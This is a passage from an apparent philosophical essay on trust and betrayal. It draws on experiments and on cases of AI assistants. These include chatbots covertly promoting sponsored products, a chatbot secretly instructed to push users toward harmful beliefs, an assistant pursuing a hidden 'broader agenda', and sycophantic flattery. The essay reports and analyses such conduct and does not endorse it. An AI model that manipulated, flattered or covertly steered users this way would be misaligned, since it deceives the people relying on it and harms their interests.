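If people are trying to avoid being wronged, it should make little difference whether they will find out. The friend who read the traveller's letters would have wronged her even if she never discovered it. *What you don't know won't hurt you* describes an experiment that kept the chance of betrayal the same but varied whether investors could learn that they had been betrayed. They invested about a third less when they could. Aimone and Houser (2011), in *Beneficial Betrayal Aversion*, also found that many people would accept the risk of losing money to a selfish partner but not the risk of finding out that he had been selfish.

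These results favour the harm-only view as an explanation of what people do. The investors seem to have been avoiding the hurt of discovering a betrayal, which is an ordinary harm. But this doesn't show that they thought an undiscovered betrayal harmless. A man may prefer not to know whether his wife has had an affair and still think that an affair would wrong him.

The dislike of discovering betrayal can also be useful. Aimone and Houser found that groups with betrayal-averse members reciprocated more and had more profitable exchanges than groups without them. One possible reason is that a selfish person does worse if others refuse to deal with him. This gives some support to the reply that our sense of betrayal is a learned reaction to the usual effects of broken trust, since people would have reason to acquire and pass on a reaction that helps them cooperate. But a useful reaction can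 also respond to a real wrong, as resentment of theft does while protecting property.

### People who trust against the odds

Other researchers have found the opposite of betrayal aversion. Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011) told participants that they had either a 46 or an 80 per cent chance of meeting a trustworthy person, and asked whether they would trust that person. The same participants also decided whether to gamble $5 on a lottery with the same odds of winning $10. At 46 per cent, the $5 bet returns only $4.60 on average. People were significantly more willing to take the risk on a person than on the lottery.

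*Does betrayal aversion really guide trust decisions towards strangers?* reports two larger studies, with 841 participants in total, that matched how likely people thought they were to win in a trust game and in a lottery. Both studies again found no sign of betrayal aversion, and participants risked their money more readily on a person than on the lottery.

Part of the disagreement may come from how the researchers put the question. Fetchenhauer and Dunning told people the odds and asked for a decision. Bohnet and Zeckhauser kept the odds secret and asked people to name the lowest chance they would accept. In theory both methods should reveal the same preference, but naming a figure is an unfamiliar task. The most common answer in the game with a stranger was 75 per cent, and some participants may have been saying how honest they thought people ought to be. Bohnet and Zeckhauser acknowledge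 that people might behave differently when given a simple choice. But the difference in method can't explain the experiments on discovery, in which the researchers compared how much people invested rather than the odds they named.

The researchers who found no aversion offer another explanation, which they call principled trustfulness. People feel uneasy about showing a stranger that they distrust him, so they may trust him even when they doubt he deserves it. Their unease resembles the embarrassment that led choosers to follow an adviser who had just admitted his advice was biased. It also fits O'Neil's claim that trust honours people, and the related idea that distrust insults them. If people will accept a bad bet to avoid insulting a stranger, they treat trust as more than a prediction of what he will do.

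Someone may have both reactions, hating the thought of a stranger cheating her and also the thought of treating him as a cheat, and the details of an experiment may determine which feeling is stronger. The claim that people generally demand better odds before trusting strangers is, for now, a weak basis for further conclusions. We can learn even less about friends from these experiments, because the players met once, anonymously, and could lose only a few dollars.

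### An AI with a "broader agenda"

A chatbot is an intermediate case because it behaves more like an adviser than an air bag does. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, Banks (2025) interviewed 28 people who were not experts in AI and showed each of them seven invented conversations with a chatbot. Five involved kinds of wrong that psychologists commonly distinguish: harm, unfairness, subversion, betrayal and degradation. The other two involved oppression and dishonesty.

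In the betrayal scenario, a user who has been talking to an AI for years asks it for a deeper answer based on their earlier conversations and gets a satisfactory one. The AI then admits that it has been using all their past chats to make itself work better and earn more, as part of what it calls "a broader agenda".

Only six participants called this bad, while fifteen had mixed feelings and six called it good, mostly because the AI had followed instructions and done its job. By contrast, 25 condemned a chatbot that gave absurd advice about how to structure a paper, and 21 condemned one that locked a worker out of leisure activities until a deadline had passed.

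Those who criticised the AI in the betrayal scenario worried about consent and its use of the data, but no participant described it as disloyal. Some undecided participants liked the improved answers, or the AI's openness, but disliked the loss of privacy. Five thought the user should have known better. "I think the AI is being AI," said one participant, who added that people should be careful about what they tell it.

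This evidence is suggestive but limited. The sample was small and included few conservatives, and a single researcher interpreted the answers. Participants knew that the conversations were invented. Banks asked whether the behaviour was good or bad, moral or immoral, but not whether the user had been betrayed. People can also resent a betrayal without mentioning loyalty. The woman who lent £500, for example, might say only that her friend had lied to her.

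The scenario was also mild. The AI had given the user what he asked for, and its admission made it look more honest. Many people already assume that technology companies profit from their data. Banks did not test a human adviser who had done the same thing, so we don't know whether participants excused the behaviour because it came from a machine. The experiment therefore does not show whether people think AI cannot betray them or would see betrayal in other circumstances.

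Even so, the interviews make the air bag studies harder to explain. Most people took a greater risk to avoid an air bag that might "betray" them, even though an air bag has no aims and never speaks. Nobody accused the chatbot of disloyalty, even though it announced an aim of its own. Perhaps "betrayal" describes the researchers' theory better than the participants' thoughts. The participants may have been reacting to the idea of a safety device that kills people. Or they may have suspected the manufacturer, which, unlike an air bag, can be careless or dishonest, although whether a maker can betray someone through a product is a separate question.

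### Feeling betrayed and being betrayed

Even if better experiments settled exactly when people feel betrayed, we would still not know when they had actually been betrayed. Jackson (2000), in *The Sense and Sensibility of Betrayal*, points out that psychologists usually study the effects of betrayal on people, for which it matters little whether the betrayal was real. A wife who wrongly believes that her husband is unfaithful may suffer as much as one who is right, though only the second has grounds for complaint against her husband.

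Jackson separates the two by setting conditions for a real violation of trust. The truster must have had good reason to trust, and the other person must have accepted that trust, explicitly or through a role such as friend or doctor. Her disappointment must also result from his neglect, indifference or deliberate choice. Jackson applies these conditions only to trust between people, so they exclude the air bag.

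The stranger in Bohnet and Zeckhauser's game can at least make a choice, but he doesn't clearly meet the conditions either. He had promised nothing and had never met the first player, who had little reason to expect generosity. The options even had neutral labels, so he had no cue that the first player was trusting him. Taking the $22 was selfish, but it is doubtful that he owed the first player an equal split. On O'Neil's account, too, he could betray the first player's trust only by breaking some other obligation. The guard who robs his employer is a much clearer case of betrayal, since he took the job of protecting the shop.

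So the experiments with the most precise figures are the least likely to involve a betrayal. Like the case of the earthquake survivors, they are poor evidence that people who feel betrayed have been wronged. But they don't show that the feeling is always mistaken, because people can feel betrayed without a betrayal in some cases and still be right in others.

Jackson's main example, from Jane Austen's *Sense and Sensibility*, shows how much a victim's hurt can depend on what she believes. Willoughby courts Marianne, leaves without explanation, ignores her letters and marries a rich woman. Marianne is afraid that he was deceiving her from the beginning. Later she learns that he had come to love her and gave her up for money, and she is relieved. Jackson says that Willoughby abandoned Marianne but did not betray her, because a betrayer keeps up the relationship in order to use it. (This is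 a narrower notion of betrayal than O'Neil's, and closer to abuse of trust.)

Marianne has lost the same man and suffered the same public humiliation whichever story is true. A defender of the harm-only view can reply that the harms are not equal, because she is less unhappy once she knows the truth. He is entitled to count her unhappiness as a harm, since we can describe distress without calling anything a betrayal. He can count an investor's dread of finding out that a partner has cheated him for the same reason.

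The harm-only view can count dread and hurt as harms and still make predictions that could prove false, provided that dread and hurt are real states that might have been absent. For example, if people hesitate to trust because discovering a betrayal would hurt, they should hesitate less when discovery is impossible, and the experiments on discovery found that they do. The view would become empty only if its defender assumed hidden distress wherever people see a betrayal, or counted the betrayal itself as a harm.

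But, as with the adviser's client, the hurt can't explain the judgement that causes it. Marianne was relieved because she had changed her mind about what Willoughby had done to her, so her relief can't have made his conduct less bad.

People also differ in how much betrayal hurts them. Suppose the adviser cheats two clients, who trust him equally, out of £10,000 each. When they find out, one lies awake for months. The other is angry for an afternoon and then gets on with her life. He has harmed the first client more and owes her more. If hurt were all that trust added, the second client would have hardly more to complain about than the cold caller's customer. Yet the adviser could not excuse himself by saying he picked her because he knew she would get over it.

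## How trust affects resistance to manipulation: an AI assistant with a hidden aim

The harm-only view depends on the factual claim that people resist manipulation less when they trust the manipulator. The evidence so far is mixed, since Sah and colleagues found that people followed an adviser more often after he admitted a bias, even though they trusted him less. AI assistants offer a better test because researchers can give hundreds of people the same manipulative adviser and vary one factor at a time.

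Suppose the adviser's client no longer wants to use an adviser, so she asks a chatbot where to keep the rest of her savings. She has used it for two years for recipes and letters to the council, and it has rarely given her a bad answer. It recommends an account at a bank that pays the chatbot's owner for each new customer, but doesn't mention the payment. Other accounts pay more interest.

*The Fake Friend Dilemma* (Erickson, 2026) names this situation, in which users trust an AI agent that seems supportive but pursues goals that conflict with their own. Such a goal may be just an instruction from the company that runs the chatbot. Both the trust and the conflict matter. If the client didn't trust the chatbot, she would compare interest rates herself, and if nobody had paid for the recommendation, trusting it would save her an afternoon. Erickson's list of harms includes covert advertising,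 political propaganda and surveillance. The phrase "fake friend" suggests betrayal, but a defender of the harm-only view could accept that everything on the list is a harm.

### What companies promise about advertising

The dilemma would be less common if companies did not let advertisers influence their assistants' answers, and OpenAI says it does not. It made that promise in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), when it began showing ads to some American users in February. By the end of August, its advertising revenue had reached a rate of $1 billion a year, according to *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, OpenAI reported in *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* that its ad business covered 89 countries and had more than 100,000 advertisers.

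OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains how the company separates ads from answers. Only people on the Free and Go plans see ads, which are labeled and usually appear below an answer. The chat model runs separately from the ad system and can't see an ad unless the user shares it. Advertisers can't change or rank the model's answers. A user who believes this has little reason to check an answer for signs of sponsorship.

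However, OpenAI's system does choose ads partly by what the user is discussing and, if she has left personalisation on, may also draw on her past chats. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a language model works out what the user wants over several messages. OpenAI says it does not share conversations with advertisers or place ads near sensitive subjects such as health and politics. But a woman who tells ChatGPT in March that she is afraid of outliving her savings might see an ad for an annuity in April. This resembles what Tom did when he used Ruth's secret to get money from her, but it is much milder because the ad is labelled and she can ignore it.

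Google also promises clear labels in AI Mode, its conversational search service. Sood (2026), in *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*, reports that in October Google announced ads in AI Mode for ten more countries and began showing them after follow-up questions in the United States. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Mode ads appear as deep as the fourth follow-up question*, describes one conversation in which ads for phones and phone cases appeared after two of the answers. Google may also soon bring ads to its Gemini chatbot. Horne (2026), in *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context*, found that the company was hiring an engineering director to develop them.

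Other companies have made different choices. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compares their official policies. Microsoft keeps paid ads apart from Copilot's answers, while Google allows them inside its AI-written search summaries in some markets. Anthropic says its assistant, Claude, will stay free of ads and that advertisers will not influence what it tells people.

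If the client's chatbot belonged to OpenAI or Anthropic, the bank's payment would therefore break a published promise. But users may also lose track of who is advising them. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", which people can talk to after clicking an ad. Someone who moves from ChatGPT to a bank's agent has gone from an adviser to a salesman, and she needs to remember this when the agent sounds just as helpful.

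Users may also overlook the commercial interests of the company that makes the assistant. In interviews for *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), people were often wary of advertisers who might have paid to put their links first, but much more relaxed about a Microsoft assistant that favoured Microsoft's own links.

### Choosing a book with a sponsored assistant

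In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested what could happen if a company let sponsors influence its assistant's advice. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a real Kindle catalogue, having picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page. The rest talked to an assistant built on one of five leading models of the time, and the researchers varied how it promoted the sponsored books.

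| How participants met the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Assistant told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

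The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored, averaged across participants. Anyone who had noticed no bias scored zero.

Placing sponsored books first in the chat made little difference to what people chose, but they often chose a sponsored book once the assistant argued for it. Trust may have made those arguments more effective, since praise works better on people who believe it. But Salvi and colleagues didn't vary how much participants trusted the assistant, so we can't tell how much of the 39-point gap between search and persuasion came from trust and how much came from salesmanship that would have worked on sceptics too.

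The warning and labels lowered the rate by less than six points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Surprisingly, the assistant that hid its persuasion was less effective than the one that came with a warning, just as the adviser had less influence when he hid his commission.

Most participants did not notice the persuasion. When the sponsored books were unlabelled and the assistant was told to promote them but not to hide that it was doing so, only 22.3 per cent of participants reported any bias. Those who suspected bias were usually right about which books the assistant had promoted.

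A suspicious user may also have a simple defence. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports tests on twelve models instructed to favour sponsored products. A request of about thirty tokens, or roughly two dozen words, stopped the favouritism in every model, but it did not work for harmful sponsored products. The tests did not include human shoppers, so they don't show how many people would make such a request. The client would probably need to suspect the chatbot before thinking of it.

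### An assistant that is always wrong

One way to test whether trust makes people easier to mislead is to give them different reasons to trust the same kind of adviser. Jones and colleagues did this in the four experiments that showed how badly people judge an AI adviser without feedback. Participants answered thirty questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each. In the first experiment, with 123 students, the researchers randomly assigned the assistant to argue for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four discussions.

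When participants saw the correct answer after each discussion, they followed a consistently right assistant 67 per cent of the time and a consistently wrong one 21 per cent. Without that feedback, the wrong assistant persuaded them 48 per cent of the time, and the right one persuaded them no more often.

At these rates, if following bad advice costs £200 each time, an assistant that is always wrong costs a user with feedback an average of £42 per question (0.21 × £200) and a user without it £96 (0.48 × £200). The client is closer to the second user, because someone whose savings account pays too little interest isn't told that another would have paid more. The rates might be different for decisions about money.

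The experiments assigned each assistant's record at random, so they show that evidence of past errors causes people to resist later advice. They also suggest that people start with a good deal of confidence in AI. Reliance was high from the beginning and fell when participants saw the assistant make mistakes, but it did not grow as a helpful assistant proved itself. In the fourth experiment, participants followed AI advisers 83 per cent of the time and human ones 65 per cent.

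But this may be evidence about reliance more than trust. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues replaced some of the conversations with a hint that only named an answer. A good record made the assistant's arguments more persuasive, but the effect was not significantly larger than it was for the hints. Participants may have been learning how often a source was right, without expecting any goodwill from it. On the other hand, a good record helped AI advisers more than human ones, which is hard to explain if people only count correct answers.

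### Exposing the tactics

A user's beliefs about an adviser's intentions may matter, as well as the adviser's record. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people see that a chatbot is manipulating them. In the October study, 488 Americans each chose a topic and exchanged seven to ten messages with a chatbot that had secret instructions to steer them towards a harmful belief. If someone asked about managing money, for example, the chatbot might encourage high-risk decisions.

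After the chatbot's third reply, 238 of the participants saw a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. Tags then marked each later reply that used a manipulative tactic. Clicking a tag showed the participant which phrase was manipulative, how it might be affecting her and what hidden incentive it might serve. The other 250 participants talked to the same chatbot without the warning or the tags.

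Participants rated how true the target belief was on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Those who received no warnings moved an average of 15.3 points towards the belief, compared with 3.3 points for those who did. The warnings also reduced people's trust that the chatbot had good intentions, from an average rating of 5.02 to 3.51.

Because the researchers assigned the warnings at random, we can conclude that the warnings caused both changes, but this doesn't show that people resisted because they trusted the chatbot less. The tags also explained what was wrong with particular phrases, and someone can discount flattery without thinking worse of the flatterer. Some participants may also have been reluctant to admit that a chatbot had changed their minds after being told it was manipulative. To isolate the effect of trust, researchers would have to lower it in one group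 without teaching that group anything about the tactics.

Participants' replies are another reason for caution. Smith and colleagues classified all 1,927 messages from people who received warnings and found no resistance in about 40 per cent. People disputed what the chatbot said in 28 per cent of messages but challenged its motives in fewer than 5 per cent. The more often people went along with the chatbot, the more their beliefs tended to change. But this is only a correlation, and the researchers point out that people who pushed back may already have been harder to persuade.

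After a debriefing at the end of the experiment revealed the chatbot's instructions, both groups trusted AI assistants in general less than they had at the start, including their honesty and competence. This resembles what happened to Nguyen's trust in other drivers after the crash. On the harm-only view, this loss of trust can count as a harm of manipulation if those other assistants deserved the trust. But if participants had been too trusting before, the experience may have done them some good. The study can't separate the effect of the conversation from that of the debriefing, because everyone had both and nobody talked to an honest chatbot.

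The client also could not easily get such warnings about a real chatbot, because the tags depended on access to the chatbot's own plan for each reply. When Smith and colleagues had another AI model identify the tactics from the text alone, its answers hardly agreed with those of human judges.

### Who notices?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested how often users notice manipulation on their own when an outsider has tampered with an AI assistant. In the February study, 303 people each used AI assistants for three tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or booking travel. The travel assistant inflated one price to push a preferred company. Of the people who saw only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6 per cent noticed anything odd.

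The 85 participants who noticed a problem had begun with slightly less trust in AI than the 218 who did not (3.68 compared with 3.96 on a five-point scale). They were also more likely to have previously had a bad experience with AI (81 per cent compared with 65 per cent). Such experiences could have both lowered their trust and taught them what AI errors look like, in which case their lower trust may not have helped them notice the problem.

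Another analysis in the same paper weakens the link further. People who began with high trust noticed problems 8.3 per cent of the time, and those who began with low trust did so 8.2 per cent of the time. Trust during the task was a much better predictor. People with low trust at that point noticed problems 23 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for others. But noticing a strange recommendation is a good reason to stop trusting an assistant, so the low trust may have been a result of noticing the problem rather than a cause.

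Li and colleagues also assigned different warnings at random. An alert that interrupted the task raised the share of people who noticed a problem to 25 per cent. Yet among those who still missed it, warnings often increased trust in the system. One said that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". The warnings in the study by Smith and colleagues reduced trust, perhaps because they attributed a motive to the chatbot. A general alert can suggest that the company is careful, but a warning that a chatbot is flattering you to get you to take financial risks is hard to find reassuring.

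Even a person who sees the relevant sign may misread it. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied "dark patterns" (manipulative or deceptive ways of steering users) by showing 34 people eleven pairs of chatbot responses. Each pair had one manipulative response and one neutral one. Participants readily objected to false claims of authority, intrusive questions and apparent commercial bias. But they often mistook flattery and long-winded politeness for ordinary helpfulness, especially if they were concentrating on a task, or relied on AI and doubted their own judgement. Some recognised a manipulative response and preferred it anyway because it was comforting or entertaining.

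The study suggests one way trust might work: a trusting user may see the same flattery as a suspicious one but interpret it more kindly. With only 34 participants, it can't establish how common these reactions are. Participants saw a neutral response next to the manipulative one, which helps explain why they spotted commercial bias when most of the book buyers did not. Someone asking a chatbot for advice normally sees only one answer.

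### A book worth keeping

The experiments make it likely that trust weakens resistance to manipulation, but the best causal evidence is about confidence in an assistant's accuracy, not in its goodwill. The harm-only view depends on trust having this effect, but the effect is also consistent with the separate-wrong view.

The researchers mainly measured choices, beliefs and trust, which don't show how wrong the manipulation was. Smith and colleagues also asked participants whether the chatbot's hidden incentive was morally wrong, but left the answers out of their paper. Even if published, the answers would not have shown whether users who trusted the chatbot had suffered a further wrong, because participants were only giving their opinion of the incentive.

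The book experiment comes closer to a case on which the two views could disagree, because the manipulation seems to have done little harm. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so on average they should have been no worse than the others. After choosing a book, participants could keep it or exchange it for a dollar. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept it, with no reliable difference between participants the assistant had tried to persuade and those who had used the search page.

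The researchers then revealed which books they had promoted and offered the same choice again. In each group that had faced persuasion, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it the first time. The share in the search group fell by only 1.2 points, which could have been chance. The books had not changed, so perhaps some participants gave theirs up because they resented what the assistant had done.

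But the fall was just as large among people who had seen the warning and labels, who had much less reason to feel deceived. A simpler explanation is that people lost a reason to think they would enjoy the novel they chose. Someone who chose a novel because an assistant praised it, and then learns that the assistant had instructions to sell it, might prefer the dollar even if she feels no resentment.

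Most of those who had kept their book kept it even after learning the truth. They could still have had a complaint, because a reader can be glad to have a book and object to how the assistant got her to choose it.

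## Whether an AI assistant or its maker can betray a user

A reader who objects to how an assistant sold her a book must decide whom to blame, because the assistant wrote the praise but other people chose which books it should praise. The client whose chatbot sent her to a bank in return for a hidden payment has the same problem. If neither the chatbot nor the company behind it can betray her, she can complain about the lost interest and an ordinary deception, but her two years of trust give her no further grounds for complaint.

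### A thermometer that answers questions

One way to reach that conclusion is to argue that people can rely on AI systems but can't properly trust them. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, comes close to this view. Like Baier, he thinks that people can betray our trust but objects can only disappoint us. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) draws the same line for robots, arguing that betrayal requires self-interest and an intention to harm. Requiring an intention to harm seems too demanding, because the friend who borrowed £500 wanted the money and may have been sorry about the harm.

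Pritchard sets a weaker condition, that an informant deserves our trust only if he tells us what he believes to be true. A liar fails this condition even if his lie happens to be true, and Pritchard thinks anyone who discovered such a lie would regard it as a betrayal. He also discusses Jennifer Lackey's example of a creationist whose job requires her to teach evolution, and who teaches it well. Her pupils learn the accepted science, but one who had given up his own creationist beliefs on her word might well feel betrayed when he found out that she didn't believe what she taught.

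A chatbot fails the condition for a different reason. In Pritchard's view, it imitates human reasoning without understanding the sentences it produces, so it can neither believe nor disbelieve them. Its false statements are therefore more like a thermometer's wrong readings than like lies. People who trust it as they would trust a person are making the mistake known as the "ELIZA effect", named after an early chatbot whose users credited it with understanding.

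Yet Pritchard doesn't recommend relying on chatbots instead. He thinks it is appropriate to rely on something only if it could not easily fail. Nobody should jump with a parachute that comes close to jamming every time because of a design flaw, even if it opens 99 times in 100. Pritchard thinks chatbots are similar, because they are usually right but can easily invent a fact or a source. Someone who believes a claim only because a chatbot made it therefore doesn't know it is true, though she can come to know it by checking.

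In other respects, he claims less than the slogan "rely on it, don't trust it" suggests. He is writing about AI as a source of information, and he leaves open whether later systems could deserve trust. He acknowledges that some researchers reject his premise that chatbots understand nothing. Part of his evidence that chatbots are indifferent to the truth is that they usually retract an invented fact as soon as a user challenges it. That evidence would not apply to a system that defended its answers when it had good reasons and abandoned them when it didn't.

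Even if Pritchard is right about all of this, it doesn't follow that harm is all that matters when a chatbot misleads someone. If a landlord adjusts the thermometer in a cold flat so that it reads 20 degrees, the thermometer has betrayed nobody, but the tenants have a complaint against the landlord. Likewise, even if a chatbot is like an instrument and can't betray a user, the user may still have a complaint against the people who built and adjusted it.

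### The company behind the assistant

The security technologist Bruce Schneier says that AI systems have no agency of their own and that, for the near future at least, some human is always responsible for what they do. In *AI and Trust* (2025), he calls online services "double agents" because customers use them as their own agents while the services secretly work for their owners too. He expects AI assistants to be worse, since a friendly conversation can easily hide the owner's aims. For example, a traveller can't tell whether a chatbot recommended an airline because the airline offered the best deal or because it had paid the AI company.

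However, another part of Schneier's argument makes it harder to accuse a company of betrayal. He distinguishes trust between people who know each other from "social trust", which is confidence that strangers and organisations will behave predictably because laws and technology make them. Someone who wants a parcel taken across town can ask a friend, which requires the first kind of trust, or pay the post office, which requires only social trust. He calls it a category error to think of a company as a friend. Confidence that an organisation will behave predictably sounds like mere reliance. Baier's customer had it when she kept buying from the local shop after a poisoning scare because she counted on its guards. If people can reasonably have only this confidence in a company, a user who feels betrayed by one has misunderstood what a company is.

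Schneier could reply that users can reasonably expect a company to keep its word, even though they would be wrong to expect affection from it. On Hawley's account, trust depends on commitment rather than goodwill, and companies often make commitments. For example, OpenAI has promised that advertisers can't change ChatGPT's answers, and a user can hold the company to that promise without thinking it is fond of her.

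The client seems to have trusted the company to be honest, even if she never thought about it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) separates trust in an assistant from trust in its developers, and trust in their competence from trust in their motives. She may have trusted the chatbot's competence without having any view of anyone's motives. But her trust in the company seems much like that of a patient who follows a leaflet from her surgery, who seldom wonders who wrote it but still trusts the writer to have been honest.

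The company's obligations to her are a separate matter. In an earlier talk with the same title, Schneier suggested changing the law to give those who control AI and hold people's data duties like those of doctors, lawyers and accountants, who must act in their clients' interests. The UK Supreme Court held in the car-finance case that a customer's trust does not create a fiduciary's duty of loyalty, and O'Neil thinks that trust creates a moral duty only where another obligation already exists. So a company that has made no promise and broken no other obligation can take advantage of trusting users without betraying their trust.

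### Betrayal defined by what a system does

It is often hard to find out what people in a company knew or intended. Ryder (2026), in *A diagnostic hierarchy of epistemic betrayal in large language models*, avoids this problem by defining betrayal without reference to anyone's intentions. On this definition, a system commits "epistemic betrayal" when people depend on it for what they know and it selects and manages misleading outputs although more transparent ones were available. An investigator could apply this test without reading the company's emails or deciding whether a chatbot has beliefs.

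The definition seems to cover too much. Suppose a car's navigation system could show a range of arrival times but always shows one exact time, because drivers prefer that. A driver who depends on it will often be misled about when she'll arrive. She may be annoyed, but it would be odd for her to say the system had betrayed her. The system also couldn't apologise or make amends, as someone who breaks a directed duty should.

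Ryder offers the framework as a tool for overseeing AI systems, and it may serve that purpose well even if it can't distinguish wrongdoing from accident. But a defender of the harm-only view could adopt the whole framework as a way to find dangerous errors. If "epistemic betrayal" is just a name for one kind of unreliability, detecting it doesn't show that anyone has committed a further wrong.

### A relationship with one person in it

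A fourth approach starts from the relationship between user and assistant. In *The Code That Binds Us*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) judge relationships with AI assistants by four values taken from good human relationships: benefit, flourishing, autonomy and care. They point out that such a relationship always has a third party, the developer. In one example, a visually impaired man doesn't register for a programme that would help him get around the city, because his assistant already does this and he expects it to continue. If the developer withdraws the service without helping him replace it, the developer has failed to care for someone it allowed to become dependent. Manzini and colleagues argue that the reasons behind the duties of doctors and therapists also apply to developers, though they don't think developers have exactly the same duties.

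Earp et al. (2025) argue in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* that how we should design and treat a social AI depends on the human role it imitates. A boss may give an employee orders, for example, but not the other way round. This would explain why a user could expect impartiality from a chatbot that acts as her financial adviser but not from one that sells shoes.

But a general-purpose assistant has no fixed role. Manzini and colleagues imagine a young person who uses an AI tutor to learn coding and starts confiding in it. The company may say it never offered him a confidant, but he could fairly answer that it built a tutor that replied as a confidant would.

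A more basic difficulty is that only the user can be held to the norms of the relationship. Manzini and colleagues accept that an assistant can imitate care but can't care, if caring involves feeling. They add that it is immune to the usual sanctions, such as a user's anger or sense of betrayal. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (2026) develops the point with the case of Replika, an app that provides AI companions. In early 2023 the app's maker removed some of the companions' features, and users said they felt as if they had lost a best friend. A human friend who breaks someone's trust can apologise and try to earn it back. Some Replika users tried to rebuild trust by continuing to talk to the altered companion, but nobody in the conversation could take responsibility for the change.

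The company could have taken responsibility for what its assistant did. So if these relationships have norms, the developer has to keep them, and the fourth approach becomes a fuller account of what companies owe. It implies that a developer owes more to people who depend on it more, whether or not they trust it. The visually impaired man would have the same complaint if he had always distrusted the company and used its assistant because he could afford nothing else. His case therefore supports a duty of care, as the case of the mother and her newborn did, but not a duty that comes from trust.

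### Answers for sale

O'Neil's five properties can help show who, if anyone, betrays a user. The duty broken must be special, specific, exclusive, based on trust, and based on knowledge of that trust. Suppose first that a company promises its users that nobody can pay to influence its assistant's answers, then secretly lets a bank do so.

Most of the properties are easy to find here. The company made the promise, so it owes its users something that rival companies don't. It has to keep payments from influencing the answers, and making sure that the recommended account is a decent one doesn't fulfill that duty. The duty doesn't extend to other matters, so a user who has never trusted the assistant with dates can't call a wrong date a betrayal. A user who never believed the promise can complain that the company broke it, but not that the company betrayed her trust.

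It is harder to show that the company knows it is trusted. Sara knew that Andy was trusting her, but the company has never heard of this client. It does know that many users believe its promise, because it published the promise to make them believe it. Similarly, a council that puts up a sign saying "Safe for swimming" knows that swimmers will trust it, even though it doesn't know which ones. This general knowledge seems to be enough, since it would be strange if a company couldn't betray its customers just because it had too many to know individually.

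The director who signed the contract with the bank knew about the promise, but the engineer who added the bank's name to a list may not have. This affects how much each of them is to blame, but the company made the promise and broke it. The bank, like the supplier who bribed the cigar buyers, paid someone else to betray the client. It didn't betray the client itself, because the client had never trusted it.

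### Flattery that nobody intended

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, because it made the model flatter users too much. Researchers call this fault sycophancy. Manzini and colleagues describe it as an accidental property of large language models, which tend to repeat back the answer a user prefers. They also point out that developers often train models on people's ratings, which are a poor guide to what people would want after careful thought.

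Suppose a man shows such a model his plan to open a restaurant. It tells him the plan is brilliant, and he invests his savings. The company rewarded answers that users liked, and users liked flattery, but nobody there wanted the model to flatter him. If manipulation requires an intention to trick someone, nobody manipulated him.

In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk argues that manipulation requires only a kind of negligence. He thinks a person who tries to get someone to do something manipulates them unless he chose his method because it shows them reasons to do it. One of Klenk's examples is a politician who gives voters good arguments for protecting the environment but cares only about winning. She would have used any other method that worked better.

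Klenk states two conditions and says that breaking either is manipulative. The first is that the influencer would have chosen a different method if this one had not revealed reasons to the other person. The politician breaks it. The second is that the method would in fact reveal reasons. This seems too strict, since a sincere teacher whose explanation baffles everyone would break it, and she is a bad teacher rather than a manipulator. The flattering model's praise also revealed no reasons to the restaurant owner, but it would be unfair to call the company manipulative on that ground alone, without knowing whether it cared about revealing reasons.

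*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk 2024) describes a website owner who uses software that tries out several designs and automatically installs the one that sells most. The winning design may include a trick, such as a subscription that is exhausting to cancel. The owner never asked for a trick, but Klenk thinks he still acts manipulatively because he was indifferent to how the design worked. A company that trains a model on users' approval without checking why they approve resembles this owner.

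By that test, withdrawing the update counts in OpenAI's favour, because it suggests that the company wanted a different method once it learned what the model was doing. A company that noticed the same flattery and kept it because users were coming back more often would clearly break Klenk's first condition.

A company that manipulates people through carelessness may not betray them. If it has committed to giving honest answers, it has failed to do what it knows users trust it to do. But O'Neil explains the wrong of betrayal as an insult to the person who trusted, and a company that promptly corrects a mistake has hardly insulted anyone, just as Sara wouldn't have insulted Andy by oversleeping and ringing him in tears. That changes if the company knows about the fault and leaves it. Suppose the model flatters one man about his restaurant on Monday, the company discovers the fault on Wednesday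 and decides not to fix it, and the model flatters another man about his restaurant on Friday. Both men lose the same amount, but the second can say that the company knew he was trusting it for an honest opinion and let the model flatter him anyway.

A defender of the harm-only view can agree that the company behaved worse on Friday, since people usually do worse when they cause harm knowingly. To show that trust matters too, we would have to compare the second man with someone who read the same flattery on Friday, didn't believe it, and lost the same sum on a restaurant he would have opened anyway. But the flattery didn't cause that man's loss, so the two cases differ in the harm it caused as well as in trust. Flattery that works only if it is believed is therefore a poor test of the two views.

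### An honest assistant and a fraudster

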